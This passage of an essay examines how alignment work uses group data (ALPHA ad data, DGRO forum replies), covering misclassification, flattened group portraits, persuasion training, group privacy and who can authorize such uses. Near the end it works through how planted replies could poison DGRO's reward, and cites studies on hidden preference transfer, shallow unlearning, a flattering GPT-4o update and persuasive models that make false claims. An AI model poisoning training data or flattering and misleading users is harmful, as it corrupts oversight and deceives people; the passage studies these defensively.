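*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) tested tools that guess gender or ethnicity from names. It compared the guesses with how 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals described themselves. The tools misclassified some groups much more often than others.

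An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a chatbot has 900 users from one group and 100 from another, and misclassifies 2% of the first group and 32% of the second. It makes 18 + 32 = 50 mistakes among 1,000 people, so its builder can truthfully advertise 95% accuracy while nearly a third of the smaller group gets the wrong treatment. A reviewer should ask for the error rate in each group, and in combinations such as older women with foreign names.

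In ALPHA's exercises on which gender an ad suits best, the only choices are male and female, so for some people neither answer is right. More accurate labels can't fix that, but a chatbot could let users describe themselves or decline to.

### When a model speaks for a whole group

Even if a model correctly identifies a user's group, she may be nothing like its picture of that group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson asked four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. In their terms, a model may *misportray* a group by giving the answers that outsiders imagine its members would give, since much online text about a group comes from people outside it. It may also *flatten* a group by giving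 answers that vary less than its members' answers do.

Flattening comes partly from how developers train models. Training rewards the most likely answer, and later rounds can narrow the range of answers further. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training on human feedback can collapse a model's range of opinions toward those of particular groups. ALPHA might reduce flattening, because its models' spread of answers moved closer to the public's on most tests, though a closer spread doesn't mean the models are right about more people.

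Suppose 60% of a group holds a view and 40% rejects it. One model always gives the majority's answer. Another picks at random, giving the majority's answer 60% of the time. The second model disagrees with a randomly chosen member whenever one of them takes the majority side and the other doesn't:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

| Model | Representativeness score | Members it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
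| Always gives the majority answer | 60 | 40% |
| Picks 60/40 at random | 100 | 48% |

The model with the perfect score is wrong about more people than the other model. Its score is still useful to a pollster who wants to estimate how the group divides. But when a user wants advice, that model guesses her view at random, while the other always assumes she agrees with the majority. Unless the builder knows more about her than her group, the chatbot would do better to ask what she thinks or explain both positions.

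The problem gets worse when a model combines several majority views into one description of a person. If 60% of a group holds the majority view on each of ten unrelated questions, only about six members in a thousand hold it on all ten (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006). A chatbot that assumed the majority view on every question would be fully right about only that small share of the group. Real opinions tend to be correlated, so the true share would usually be higher, but it could still be small.

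### Worse treatment by association

Accurate knowledge of a group can also lead to worse advice for its members. To show why alignment matters, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite a study in which leading chatbots advised women and minorities to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified white men, with gaps of up to $120,000 for the same job. They propose teaching models more about what different groups think and do. But if women in a profession do ask for less, a model that has learned this accurately may advise a woman to ask for less too. To prevent that, the builder has to decide that her gender shouldn't affect the answer, and more data on women's behavior can't replace that decision.

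A group inference can harm someone who doesn't belong to the group. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) describes a messaging app whose users come mostly from one political community. Even if nobody can read the messages, using the app suggests a person's politics. Someone who installed it only to talk to a cousin would attract the same suspicion.

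The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has argued that European law already has a suitable concept for such cases, *discrimination by association*. In 2015 the EU Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters at a normal height in most places but six or seven meters up in a mainly Roma district, where customers couldn't read them. A shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma complained, and the court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could protect her because she suffered the same disadvantage. Wachter would apply this reasoning to companies that sort people by presumed interests. A customer could then complain of being treated like a member of a protected group without proving that she belonged to it or revealing whether she did.

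This would help someone if a chatbot steered her away from a mortgage because her purchases resembled those of an ethnic minority. But discrimination law doesn't cover most everyday advice, so builders have to test for the problem themselves. They can send the model the same question many times, changing only the name, the neighborhood or the shops the user mentions, and have people compare the answers without seeing those details.

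### Learning values and learning to target

ALPHA's four exercises closely match the steps of an advertising campaign. A campaigner could use a model trained on them to find the group most likely to respond, write that group a message, adapt it for a second group, and rewrite it to get better results. A diagram in the 2026 paper includes a request to make an ad about protecting the ocean perform better with a Midwestern audience. The preprint urges other researchers to adopt ethical guidelines when working with "persuasive language models."

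The exercises in making ads more persuasive adapt a task from *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). These exercises and the ad-writing ones did the most to raise ALPHA's match with public opinion, so the training that seems to convey group values also teaches how to sell to those groups.

How well that training would work on people is uncertain. Bhattacharyya and colleagues evaluated their models mainly by how closely the wording of the generated ads resembled the real ads, and by how well the models predicted the real ads. Neither test measures whether the ads would change anyone's mind or lead anyone to buy something.

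*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses headline experiments run by the website Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. An ordinary small model picked the more popular of two headlines 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After training on the click records, it was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training. So training on behavior can make a small, cheap model very good at predicting what attracts attention. However, ALPHA lacks both the real clicks and the random assignment that this study had.

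Their data also included no information about the readers, so the result doesn't show that matching messages to groups helps. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade raised its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51%, while tailoring the arguments to each person added little. The more persuasive models also tended to make more false claims. If this holds for ads, the main risk in ALPHA's persuasion exercises is that the model becomes more persuasive, and perhaps less honest, with everyone.

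The group labels could still do harm by helping a campaign choose whom to reach. Chen and colleagues compared gambling ads as a share of all the ads people were shown. After adjusting for other traits, the share for people looking for work was 2.9 times that for full-time workers, and the share for people who hadn't finished school was 2.5 times that for people with a bachelor's degree. The data showed no comparable pattern of exclusion from job and education ads. A model that learned from these records could recommend unemployed people as a promising audience for betting ads. ALPHA labels people only by age, gender and state, but a builder with richer data could add income or employment.

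The Zurich researchers' AI accounts used guessed traits to argue with individual Reddit users, and *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* describes a live test of AI-written ads on Meta's platforms, aimed at four demographic groups. A builder could run a similar test with a harmless product, comparing ads written by the model before and after training. If the trained model's ads do better, the builder should treat the model as a persuasion tool when deciding who may have it, even if the project's purpose was to learn values. Yew and colleagues mention systems that check each request against a list of permitted computations and could block computations on specified demographic groups. A builder can't impose such checks on copies of the data or model that others have downloaded.

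### Does a group have a claim of its own?

Most of these harms could reach a woman in Texas who has never used Facebook. *Group privacy* is the idea that a group can have a claim over what others infer about it, apart from its members' individual claims. Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot collected the main arguments in *Group Privacy* (2017). Floridi compares most people to sardines. A fishing boat tries to catch the whole shoal, so protecting one sardine requires protecting the shoal. Taylor has written about anonymized phone records from Côte d'Ivoire that a mobile operator gave to researchers soon after a civil conflict. Someone could have used such records to follow an ethnic community's movements without identifying any caller.

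An obvious objection is that many groups in modern data analysis exist only because software created them. People who pause at hiking ads late at night don't know one another, have no common goal and may be grouped differently next week. A claim normally protects somebody's interests, and it is hard to see what interests these people have as a group.

In *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017), Brent Mittelstadt distinguishes groups that people form around a shared purpose, such as a trade union, from groups they belong to by birth or circumstance, such as an ethnic minority, and from temporary groups that analysts assemble. He argues that even an assembled group can have a claim, because the label affects how companies treat its members and so helps shape who they can be. Since the members don't know the group exists, someone else would have to press the claim for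 them.

A skeptic can accept Mittelstadt's whole account of harm and still reject the group's claim. Each late-night hiker has an interest in not being judged by a label she has never heard of, and those individual interests added together may explain the whole wrong. Wachter's later work on what she calls *artificial immutability* supports something close to this. People can't leave a group if they don't know that it exists or how software assigned them to it, so the label resembles a trait they can't change. Her argument doesn't require the group to have a mind or a purpose.

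The skeptic seems right about groups that software invents, but that point has little bearing on either of the main projects here. ALPHA makes claims about women, older people and Texans, who had shared interests long before Meta sold ads. The eating-disorder forums that DGRO learns from have members who know one another, and some have moderators and rules. Such groups can be wronged collectively, as the Havasupai were when researchers used their blood to contradict the tribe's account of its origins.

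*Two Concepts of Group Privacy* (Michele Loi and Markus Christen, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of claim. The first protects what group members tell each other in confidence, and the second protects them against inferences from traits they share. Members of a closed forum can make the first claim against a builder who copies their posts. Texan women can make only the second against ALPHA, since they never confided anything to one another.

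That second claim can't be absolute. If every unwelcome inference about a group violated its privacy, the county health office couldn't find out that residents over 65 miss appointments because the buses stop at six. The claim is more plausible as a protection against particular uses of an inference, such as applying it to individuals or using it to sell to them.

### The harm of being left out

If a group is removed from the data, the model still relies on what it learned about that group from its original text and its raters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) found that the models of the time matched the opinions of people over 65 and widowed people particularly badly. One model trained with human feedback approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, so the feedback had nearly erased the disagreement among Americans from its answers. An elderly widow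 who asks such a model about moving in with her daughter may get an answer based on the assumptions of a 28-year-old contract rater with a degree.

Yew and colleagues describe a related tension in facial recognition systems. People may not want to be "seen" by a company that collects their pictures, but they also risk being "mis-seen", because a system trained without people like them may work badly when they have to use it. An objection to group data is incomplete if it leaves out this second harm, which can be as serious as the first and often falls on people whom technology already serves badly.

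For ALPHA, the evidence of this harm is weaker than the argument suggests. Leaving out a region's ads didn't specifically worsen the model's match with that region, and leaving out the Northeast made the least difference overall, so this doesn't show that Americans whose state is missing from the ads get a worse model. The case may be stronger for the eating-disorder forums, where outsiders could mistake harmful replies for supportive ones.

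A builder can learn about a neglected group without relying only on its members' ads. It could survey 500 people over 65, pay some of them to rate answers, or use ad data to find questions on which the model seems wrong and then ask people directly. These methods cost more per answer, but they give people a chance to explain what the model gets wrong. The argument from exclusion therefore supports learning about neglected groups, but using their behavior only where the alternatives are impractical.

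### Weighing the two harms

A reviewer can compare the harms by testing the model with members of the group. The builder recruits perhaps 200 of them, asks their views on the relevant questions, and has each person rate answers the model gave with and without the group data, without telling them which is which. The reviewer then looks separately at the ratings from members who hold the group's majority view and from those who don't.

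Suppose 60% hold the majority view, and the results are as follows.

| Members | Satisfied without the group data | Satisfied with it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view (60%) | 50% | 70% |
| Minority view (40%) | 50% | 30% |
| Whole group | 50% | 54% |

Satisfaction across the whole group is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54%, so a builder could report that the data improved the model for the group. But satisfaction among members with the minority view fell by 20 percentage points, and these members may already be at odds with their neighbors. The builder should first try a version that learns the range of views in the group without assuming which one a user holds. If that version raises satisfaction among the majority to 60% and leaves the minority at 50%, satisfaction across the whole group reaches 56% and neither subgroup is worse off.

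User satisfaction isn't enough to judge the advice, as OpenAI found when users liked a model that flattered them. The reviewer should also have specialists check the advice in areas such as health and money, where a pleasing answer can do lasting damage.

The right balance depends on the use. For the health office's estimate, being left out is the greater danger, because a wrong guess about residents over 65 could leave them without a clinic, while a rough group average exposes nobody. The office should use the data, publish the likely error and confirm the result with a survey. For an assistant in a single forum, the reviewer should weigh what members gain from being understood against the risk to those who disagree with the forum's norms, including people trying to recover.

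Setting defaults requires the most caution because a wrong assumption affects many people who can't see it. A builder can properly use group data to learn that its chatbot treats a view held by millions as strange or shameful, and then teach the chatbot to explain that view fairly to anyone who asks. The builder shouldn't use the data to make the chatbot assume that a particular user holds the view because of her age, gender or state. The persuasion exercises need a separate justification because making a model better at selling to neglected groups doesn't meet those groups' needs.

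## Deciding who may authorize the use

A builder can pass every earlier check and still need permission from someone entitled to give it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision, to each stage of building an AI system, starting with whether to build it at all. For ALPHA, someone would have had to decide, before the researchers collected any ads, whether a company may teach a chatbot what Texan women respond to.

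### Four tests of an authorizer

A reviewer can judge anyone who claims the right to approve a project by four tests:

1. *Mandate.* Did the people affected, or a process they accept, give the authorizer the right to decide for them?
2. *Scope.* Does that right cover this use and everyone it will affect?
3. *Accountability.* Can those people get reasons, appeal, and remove or penalize whoever decided badly?
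4. *Power to withdraw.* Can the authorizer actually stop the use later?

Suppose the members of an eating-disorder forum elect their moderators, who approve an assistant for the forum. The moderators have a mandate, and the members can vote them out. If the builder then sells the model to a diet company, the approval fails on scope, because the members never gave the moderators authority over the company's customers. If the contract doesn't let the moderators switch the assistant off, it also fails on withdrawal.

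### Individuals and their groups

The argument for letting individuals decide is that each person knows best what she endorses. In Mozilla's Common Voice project, for example, volunteers choose to record sentences in their own language, and Mozilla has released the recordings for anyone to use, including companies. But software built from the recordings affects everyone who speaks the language, even people who would have refused.

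In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share some trait. Horizontal relations allow data about one person to shape decisions about another. In one example, a man's photo of his tattoo helps train software that immigration authorities then use against someone with a similar tattoo. Paying the man, or asking more clearly for his consent, would not help the second person. Viljoen concludes that people should govern such data through democratic institutions.

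She argues convincingly that individual control has limits, but she leaves open which institution should decide. The immigration authority in her example may answer to an elected government, so the person with the tattoo would also need rights that a majority can't remove.

Indigenous peoples have gone furthest in governing data through their own institutions. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in response to earlier principles that encouraged researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. The earlier principles didn't cover who should benefit from the data or decide how it is used. Under CARE, Indigenous peoples have authority over data about them as well as data they collected.

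Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, put similar ideas into practice. In 2018 it asked people to read phrases aloud in Māori, gathered about 300 hours of labeled speech in ten days, and used it to build speech recognition software. Its license is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and it decides whether a proposed project would benefit Māori. It therefore has a mandate to approve or refuse uses, and it has turned down companies that wanted the data.

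Te Hiku can control only the data it holds. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition system released in 2022, on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the internet. Te Hiku objected publicly but couldn't stop it. A group's institutions can also neglect some of its members. Reddit moderators usually founded their forum or were invited by other moderators, so members of an eating-disorder community may have had no say in who would approve an assistant like DGRO's.

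### Platforms, developers and ethics boards

The platform has a practical advantage over every other candidate. Only Meta knows which accounts saw ALPHA's ads, so only Meta could notify those people or count their objections. But platforms profit from data about their users. In 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google train AI on its posts, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and the people who wrote the posts had no vote on the deal.

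Better procedures don't fully solve this problem. Meta funds an Oversight Board that hears appeals against its moderation decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that such a body can improve how a company uses its power but can't explain why the company should have that power.

The developer understands the model best and can act fastest, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. It can also publish its rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, which it says helps outsiders tell whether a strange answer is a mistake or intended. But the developer's mandate to decide for others is weak. OpenAI itself writes that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behavior for everyone, yet its staff approve the Model Spec.

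An ethics board can include people who don't gain from the project, but its advice may not be binding. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted eight to four against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Resigning worked because it embarrassed the company publicly. A board reviewing an obscure training dataset would have less leverage, so it needs a written right to stop the project. Even then, the board would be checking the builder's work on behalf of people who didn't choose the board.

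### Legislatures and regulators

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case for using law as a source of norms for AI. In a democracy, lawmakers act in public, voters can remove them, and courts have long practice in applying old rules to new situations. Company-written policies lack these advantages. Unlike a consent form, a legislature can also protect people who have never heard of ALPHA.

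Regulators can forbid a use or allow it with conditions. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify people and make it easier for them to object.

Legislation is slow, and no statute specifies how much weight a chatbot should give family duty when a man asks about lending money to his brother. Kolt and colleagues therefore describe law as a minimum that other methods have to add to. They also ask whose law should apply when the developer, the servers and the user are in different places. The Texas legislature, for example, has a mandate only from Texans, but chatbot defaults based on its laws would also affect people in Kenya.

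### Asking the public

Public processes can recruit people whom companies and parliaments don't normally hear from. The best-known AI example is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran in 2023. They invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, using an online tool called Polis. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. *CALMA* (2025) points out that participants in this process propose the values themselves, unlike in methods that add up people's preferences between answers.

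Polis sorts people by how they vote and looks for statements that every cluster supports. Its consensus score multiplies the clusters' rates of agreement. Suppose there are two clusters, of 800 and 200 people:

| Statement | Agreement in the larger cluster | Agreement in the smaller cluster | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

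A simple majority vote would rank A first, but Polis ranks B higher. This keeps the larger cluster from outvoting the smaller one, but it leaves contested questions open. In the real project, one statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the clusters disagreed about them.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two were about equally capable, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the experiment, notes that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. That result is encouraging about the quality of the principles, but it doesn't show that 1,000 Americans could authorize anything for users elsewhere, or for Americans who voted the other way.

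About a third of the participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English. Each participant ranked answers to between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen and explained the rankings, but did not review the Model Spec itself.

OpenAI turned these responses into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for disagreements between the participants and the Spec, drafted new wording, and tested whether it reduced those disagreements. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a model checked them against participants' written reasons. The automated method missed a preference that the researcher noticed, which was that participants would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

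Staff then decided which changes to adopt. They separated clarifications of the Spec's existing principles from changes to those principles, and said they were less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority. They also weighed risks that participants hadn't considered. For example, someone who ranks answers to a single political request isn't asked to think about a campaign sending millions of such requests. OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next release of the Spec.

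This was consultation, and it was more consequential than most because public responses changed a document that governs a widely used product. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions. It didn't show participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them. That is a little too harsh, since Anthropic took a principle on disability rights from its public experiment and used it to train Claude 3. Still, in both cases the public could only make suggestions that the company was free to decline.

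| Candidate | Mandate | Scope | Accountability | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Strong for herself | Her own records | Answers only for herself | Her records, from the next retraining |
| Group institution | Strong if members chose it | Its own members | Good if members can replace it | Strong only over data it holds |
| Platform | Weak | Its users, but no one else | Mostly to owners and regulators | Can cut off future data |
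| Developer | Weak | Its own product | Mostly to owners and customers | Strong for models it runs |
| Ethics board | Borrowed from whoever appointed it | Often only research subjects | Usually weak | Depends on its written powers |
| Legislature or regulator | Strong in a democracy | One territory | Elections and courts | Strong, but slow |
| Public panel | Moderate, if members are chosen at random | The questions it receives | Weak once it disbands | None, unless someone grants it |

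### Does authorization have to be democratic?

The table favors bodies that answer to the people affected, which assumes that the public should have a say. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, test that assumption. They contrast democratic approaches with "epistocratic" ones, in which experts on ethics decide. Proof that certain values were right would justify imposing them, but nobody can offer such proof because reasonable people disagree. Supporters of democracy hope that giving everyone a fair say can justify the choice instead.

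One argument is that democracy gives better answers. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, larger groups are more reliable if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, and among 101 people, 98% of the time. But if each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 people is right only 2% of the time. Forum votes also aren't independent, because people can see how others voted. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote too, and that the theorem requires a correct answer to exist, which is disputed.

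The other argument is that imposing values on people wrongs them even if the results are good. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version concerns coercion, and they say its defenders have to establish four claims:

1. An AI system's rules can coerce its users.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process could justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify it.

They find difficulties with all four. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat. The refusal doesn't coerce a customer who can easily use another assistant or go to the store, but it may if everyone has to shop through that assistant. A democratic process also needs rules about who votes and how, and someone has to justify those rules before the process can justify anything else. And if people accept only what everyone can agree on, the result may contain too little to guide a model, as the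 dropped Polis statements suggest.

One way experts can act under moral uncertainty is to score each option under several moral theories and weight the scores by how plausible each theory is. Suppose urging the man to lend to his brother scores 10 under a theory with 60% of the weight and −20 under a theory with 40%. The weighted score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a neutral answer that scores 1 under both would be better. But the experts would still have to choose the theories and the weights, and the man could reasonably ask who gave them that authority.

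Steingrüber and Baum favor a mixture of expert judgment and public input, with safeguards against AI monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too uniform. The second safeguard matters for ALPHA. A chatbot with defaults taken from ad audiences doesn't coerce users who can switch to another, but switching wouldn't help if most developers trained on the same dataset. The coercion argument also doesn't cover people who aren't users, such as a Texan woman who never opens the chatbot but could still object to what it tells others about her.

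Abiri focuses on *legitimacy*, or what gives someone the right to set a system's objectives, rather than on alignment, which concerns whether the system pursues good ones. In the sociological sense Abiri uses, power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe it is rightful. Social media companies gave people far more ways to speak and still faced a public revolt over who had put them in charge. A well-behaved chatbot could provoke the same reaction.

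Abiri proposes that public bodies people already recognize make the most important rules and explain them in familiar forms, and that everyone have access to an impartial review. Having an existing body convene a public process also partly solves the problem of who sets the rules for that process, because people have already had some chance to contest how the body works.

People can believe that power is rightful when it isn't. Abiri describes research in China in which policies, even censorship of online speech, seemed more legitimate simply because they took the form of law. A polished consultation could also make a chatbot seem more legitimate. A reviewer should therefore check what power the public actually had, as well as whether people say they accept the result.

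Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, reply that a fair process can still produce bad norms. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly, with majorities in some countries. A chatbot that reflected the view of such a majority would endorse hitting children. Kazeev and Phan would require every model to meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, they would have it adapt to local customs and to real disagreements, such as how much adult children owe their parents.

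A floor handles the worst cases well and limits what any authorizer on the list can approve, but this floor is less decisive than Kazeev and Phan suggest. Accuracy helps with corporal punishment, because a truthful model would have to mention the evidence of harm. It helps less with contempt for a minority, which needn't rest on a factual mistake. Somebody must also write the floor. Kazeev and Phan say developers should publish each version with reasons and let affected communities challenge it, but that leaves open who decides when a challenge succeeds.

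### When nobody represents the group

Roughly two million women aged 25 to 34 live in Texas, and they have no council, elected leader or moderators of their own. The state legislature represents them along with all other Texans. If an advocacy group offered to speak for them on abortion, for example, another group would claim to represent them in taking the opposite position.

In ALPHA's case, the data doesn't even describe them directly. Meta's archive gives an ad's audience by state, and separately by age and gender. If 8% of an audience is in Texas and 12% consists of women aged 25 to 34, a builder might multiply the two and estimate that about 1% are Texan women in that age group. That assumes the audience in Texas has the same mix of ages and genders as the audience elsewhere. The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 8%.

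Bachmann and colleagues suggest that advocacy organizations, civil society groups or regulators could stand in for a public that can't take part directly. This works for technical questions on which the public broadly agrees, such as whether a builder tested its model properly. It works badly when the public is divided, because the choice of organization then largely determines the answer.

A random panel of the women themselves would be better, but it has to be large enough to include people with minority views. If one woman in ten holds a particular view, a panel of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9^12). With 50 members, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A public university or state agency should choose and pay the panel, rather than the builder. It should also show the panel the model's actual answers about young Texan women and let it hear from critics. The panel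 should then vote on specific uses, and a bare majority shouldn't be enough to approve a use that the dissenting members overwhelmingly reject.

Even so, the other two million women never chose these 50. A panel can show what women like them would probably accept after thinking it over, which supports a limited and temporary approval but doesn't let the panel waive other women's objections. If the builder won't pay for a panel, it should treat the group as having refused any use that would change how a chatbot treats its members.

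### Who can approve each use

**Describing.** The county health office can approve its own estimate of how many older residents want an evening clinic. It has a mandate from an elected county government, its authority covers the residents concerned, those residents can complain at a public meeting, and the office can discard the estimate at any time. A university team that estimates opinion has no such mandate, but approval from an ethics board and a published error rate should be enough if nobody uses the estimates to make decisions about individuals.

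When a builder adapts an assistant to a community, that community should decide whether to allow it. A forum's members should vote, with a separate count for those who post rarely, because the most active members already dominate the data. The builder must be willing to switch the assistant off if the members ask. For an eating-disorder forum, clinicians should also be able to veto the project, since members who are ill may vote for something that makes them worse.

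**Setting defaults.** No single candidate passes all four tests, because the defaults affect users everywhere as well as the groups in the data. The best available arrangement is to divide the decision. The law sets the outer limits, and panels drawn from users and the groups described decide which value sources are acceptable. The developer carries out the decision and publishes its reasons, and an independent body can suspend the resulting defaults. This counts as authorization only if the panels have real power, so a developer that can overrule them should have to explain why to the independent body before doing so.

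ALPHA has nothing like this. Its builders did not ask the audiences or the groups described. By these tests, a developer could use ALPHA for rough descriptions after checking them against surveys, but nobody has authorized it as a source of defaults.

### What an authorization has to contain

A yes without conditions is hard to enforce. The forum's approval might look like this:

| Item | What the forum might require |
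|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Suggesting replies to members who ask. No sale, no advertising and no use outside the forum |
| End date | Twelve months, after which the assistant stops unless members vote to renew it |
| Disclosure | A label on every reply, and a page that lists the data used, the dates and who approved it |
| Monitoring | Monthly checks for drift and planted votes, with a clinician reading a sample of replies |
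| Objections | Any member can challenge a reply. Someone outside the builder answers within two weeks and can suspend the assistant |

The approval will never cover every question in advance. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who have to apply general rules to cases nobody imagined when the rules were written. Judges give reasons, which later judges can follow or criticize. The forum could similarly name a person to rule on unclear cases and publish each ruling, so that the builder can't settle all of them in its own favor.

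*Drift* means that the community or the model changes after approval. The forum can detect it by asking the assistant the same 100 questions every month and having members compare the answers with the ones they approved. If more than, say, ten answers have changed in substance, members should vote on the assistant again. This check also catches changes, intended or not, from the builder retraining the model on newer posts.

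Manipulation can require surprisingly little effort. DGRO scores a reply by its average closeness to about 150 accepted replies from similar conversations. Suppose a supportive reply has a closeness of 0.3 to each of them, a harmful one has 0.1, and the two have a closeness of 0.1 to each other. The supportive reply wins easily. Now suppose that someone plants copies of the harmful reply in similar conversations and gets them accepted, so that they replace 28 of the 150:

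harmful reply: (122 × 0.1 + 28 × 1) ÷ 150 = 0.268

supportive reply: (122 × 0.3 + 28 × 0.1) ÷ 150 = 0.263

The harmful reply now ranks higher, and DGRO would teach the model to prefer it. The builder can check for this by recalculating the rankings without new accounts and the few accounts that vote most. If the order of many pairs reverses, someone should look at those accounts before training continues.

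### How far training can be undone

The power to withdraw also depends on what a builder can remove from a model. The most reliable way to remove training is to go back to the version from before it. ALPHA's builders trained existing Llama models, so anyone using the ALPHA versions can return to the originals. A builder can make this easier by storing the new training in an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that leaves the original model unchanged, and deleting the adapter to withdraw the training.

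This fails once the builder has mixed the data into a larger training run. The builder would then have to retrain the whole model or try *unlearning*, which means altering a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Unlearning often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhiwei Zhang et al., 2025) tested models that had supposedly unlearned certain texts. The models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge, and 83% after they were compressed by rounding their parameters, a common way to save memory.

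Newer methods work better but take more computation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues took a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, partly scrambled a copy of its parameters, and trained the copy to imitate the model. The copy resisted attempts to restore the unwanted ability about as well as a model trained from scratch without the data. Producing it took 60 to 80% as much computation as training from scratch.

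These experiments removed knowledge or skills that a tester can look for directly. A default, such as a slight inclination to advise family loyalty, is harder to find because no single fact reveals it and it may come from many sources. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model made to like owls could pass the preference to another model through training data consisting only of numbers, as long as both came from the same original model. An authorization for one model should therefore also cover any model trained on its output.

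Removing one person's data will also rarely change what a model concludes about her group. In the forum of 2,000 members where 1,100 prefer blunt advice, the share is 55%. If one of those 1,100 leaves, it falls to 54.98%. Her withdrawal protects her own posts, but only the community as a whole can withdraw the conclusion about its members. Someone acting for the community must therefore be able to end the use. Before approval, the builder should switch to the old model on a test day to show that it can carry out that order.

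### What the two projects promise

Neither ALPHA nor DGRO specifies who may authorize its use. Gerard and Volkova do list minimum conditions for deploying DGRO. In the AVA50M preprint, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who developed ALPHA, promise an acceptable-use policy for the dataset.

| Condition | DGRO | AVA50M preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Unsuitable across a whole platform. Only an analytical tool without governance, community consent and redress | Bans spam, deception, passing off a model's text as human-written, political campaigning and lobbying |
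| End date | None | None |
| Disclosure | Openness about the use of community data | The builders record each request for the dataset |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks for drift, and human oversight where stakes are high | The builders monitor use "to the best of our abilities" |
| Way to object | Feedback and opt-outs where feasible. Consultation first in sensitive communities | None for the people described. Users of the data get a forum to discuss it |

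Gerard and Volkova's conditions are closer to an authorization because they give the community a part in the decision. Their weak point is the phrase "where feasible", which lets the builder judge its own reasons for not complying. Gerard and Volkova also warn about coordinated votes but don't require a specific check for them.

The AVA50M policy is mainly meant to stop outsiders from misusing the dataset. It doesn't cover whether a developer may use the data to set a chatbot's defaults, because that is close to what Bhattacharyya and colleagues built the dataset for. A developer could follow every rule in the policy without telling any women in Texas what its chatbot had learned to assume about them.
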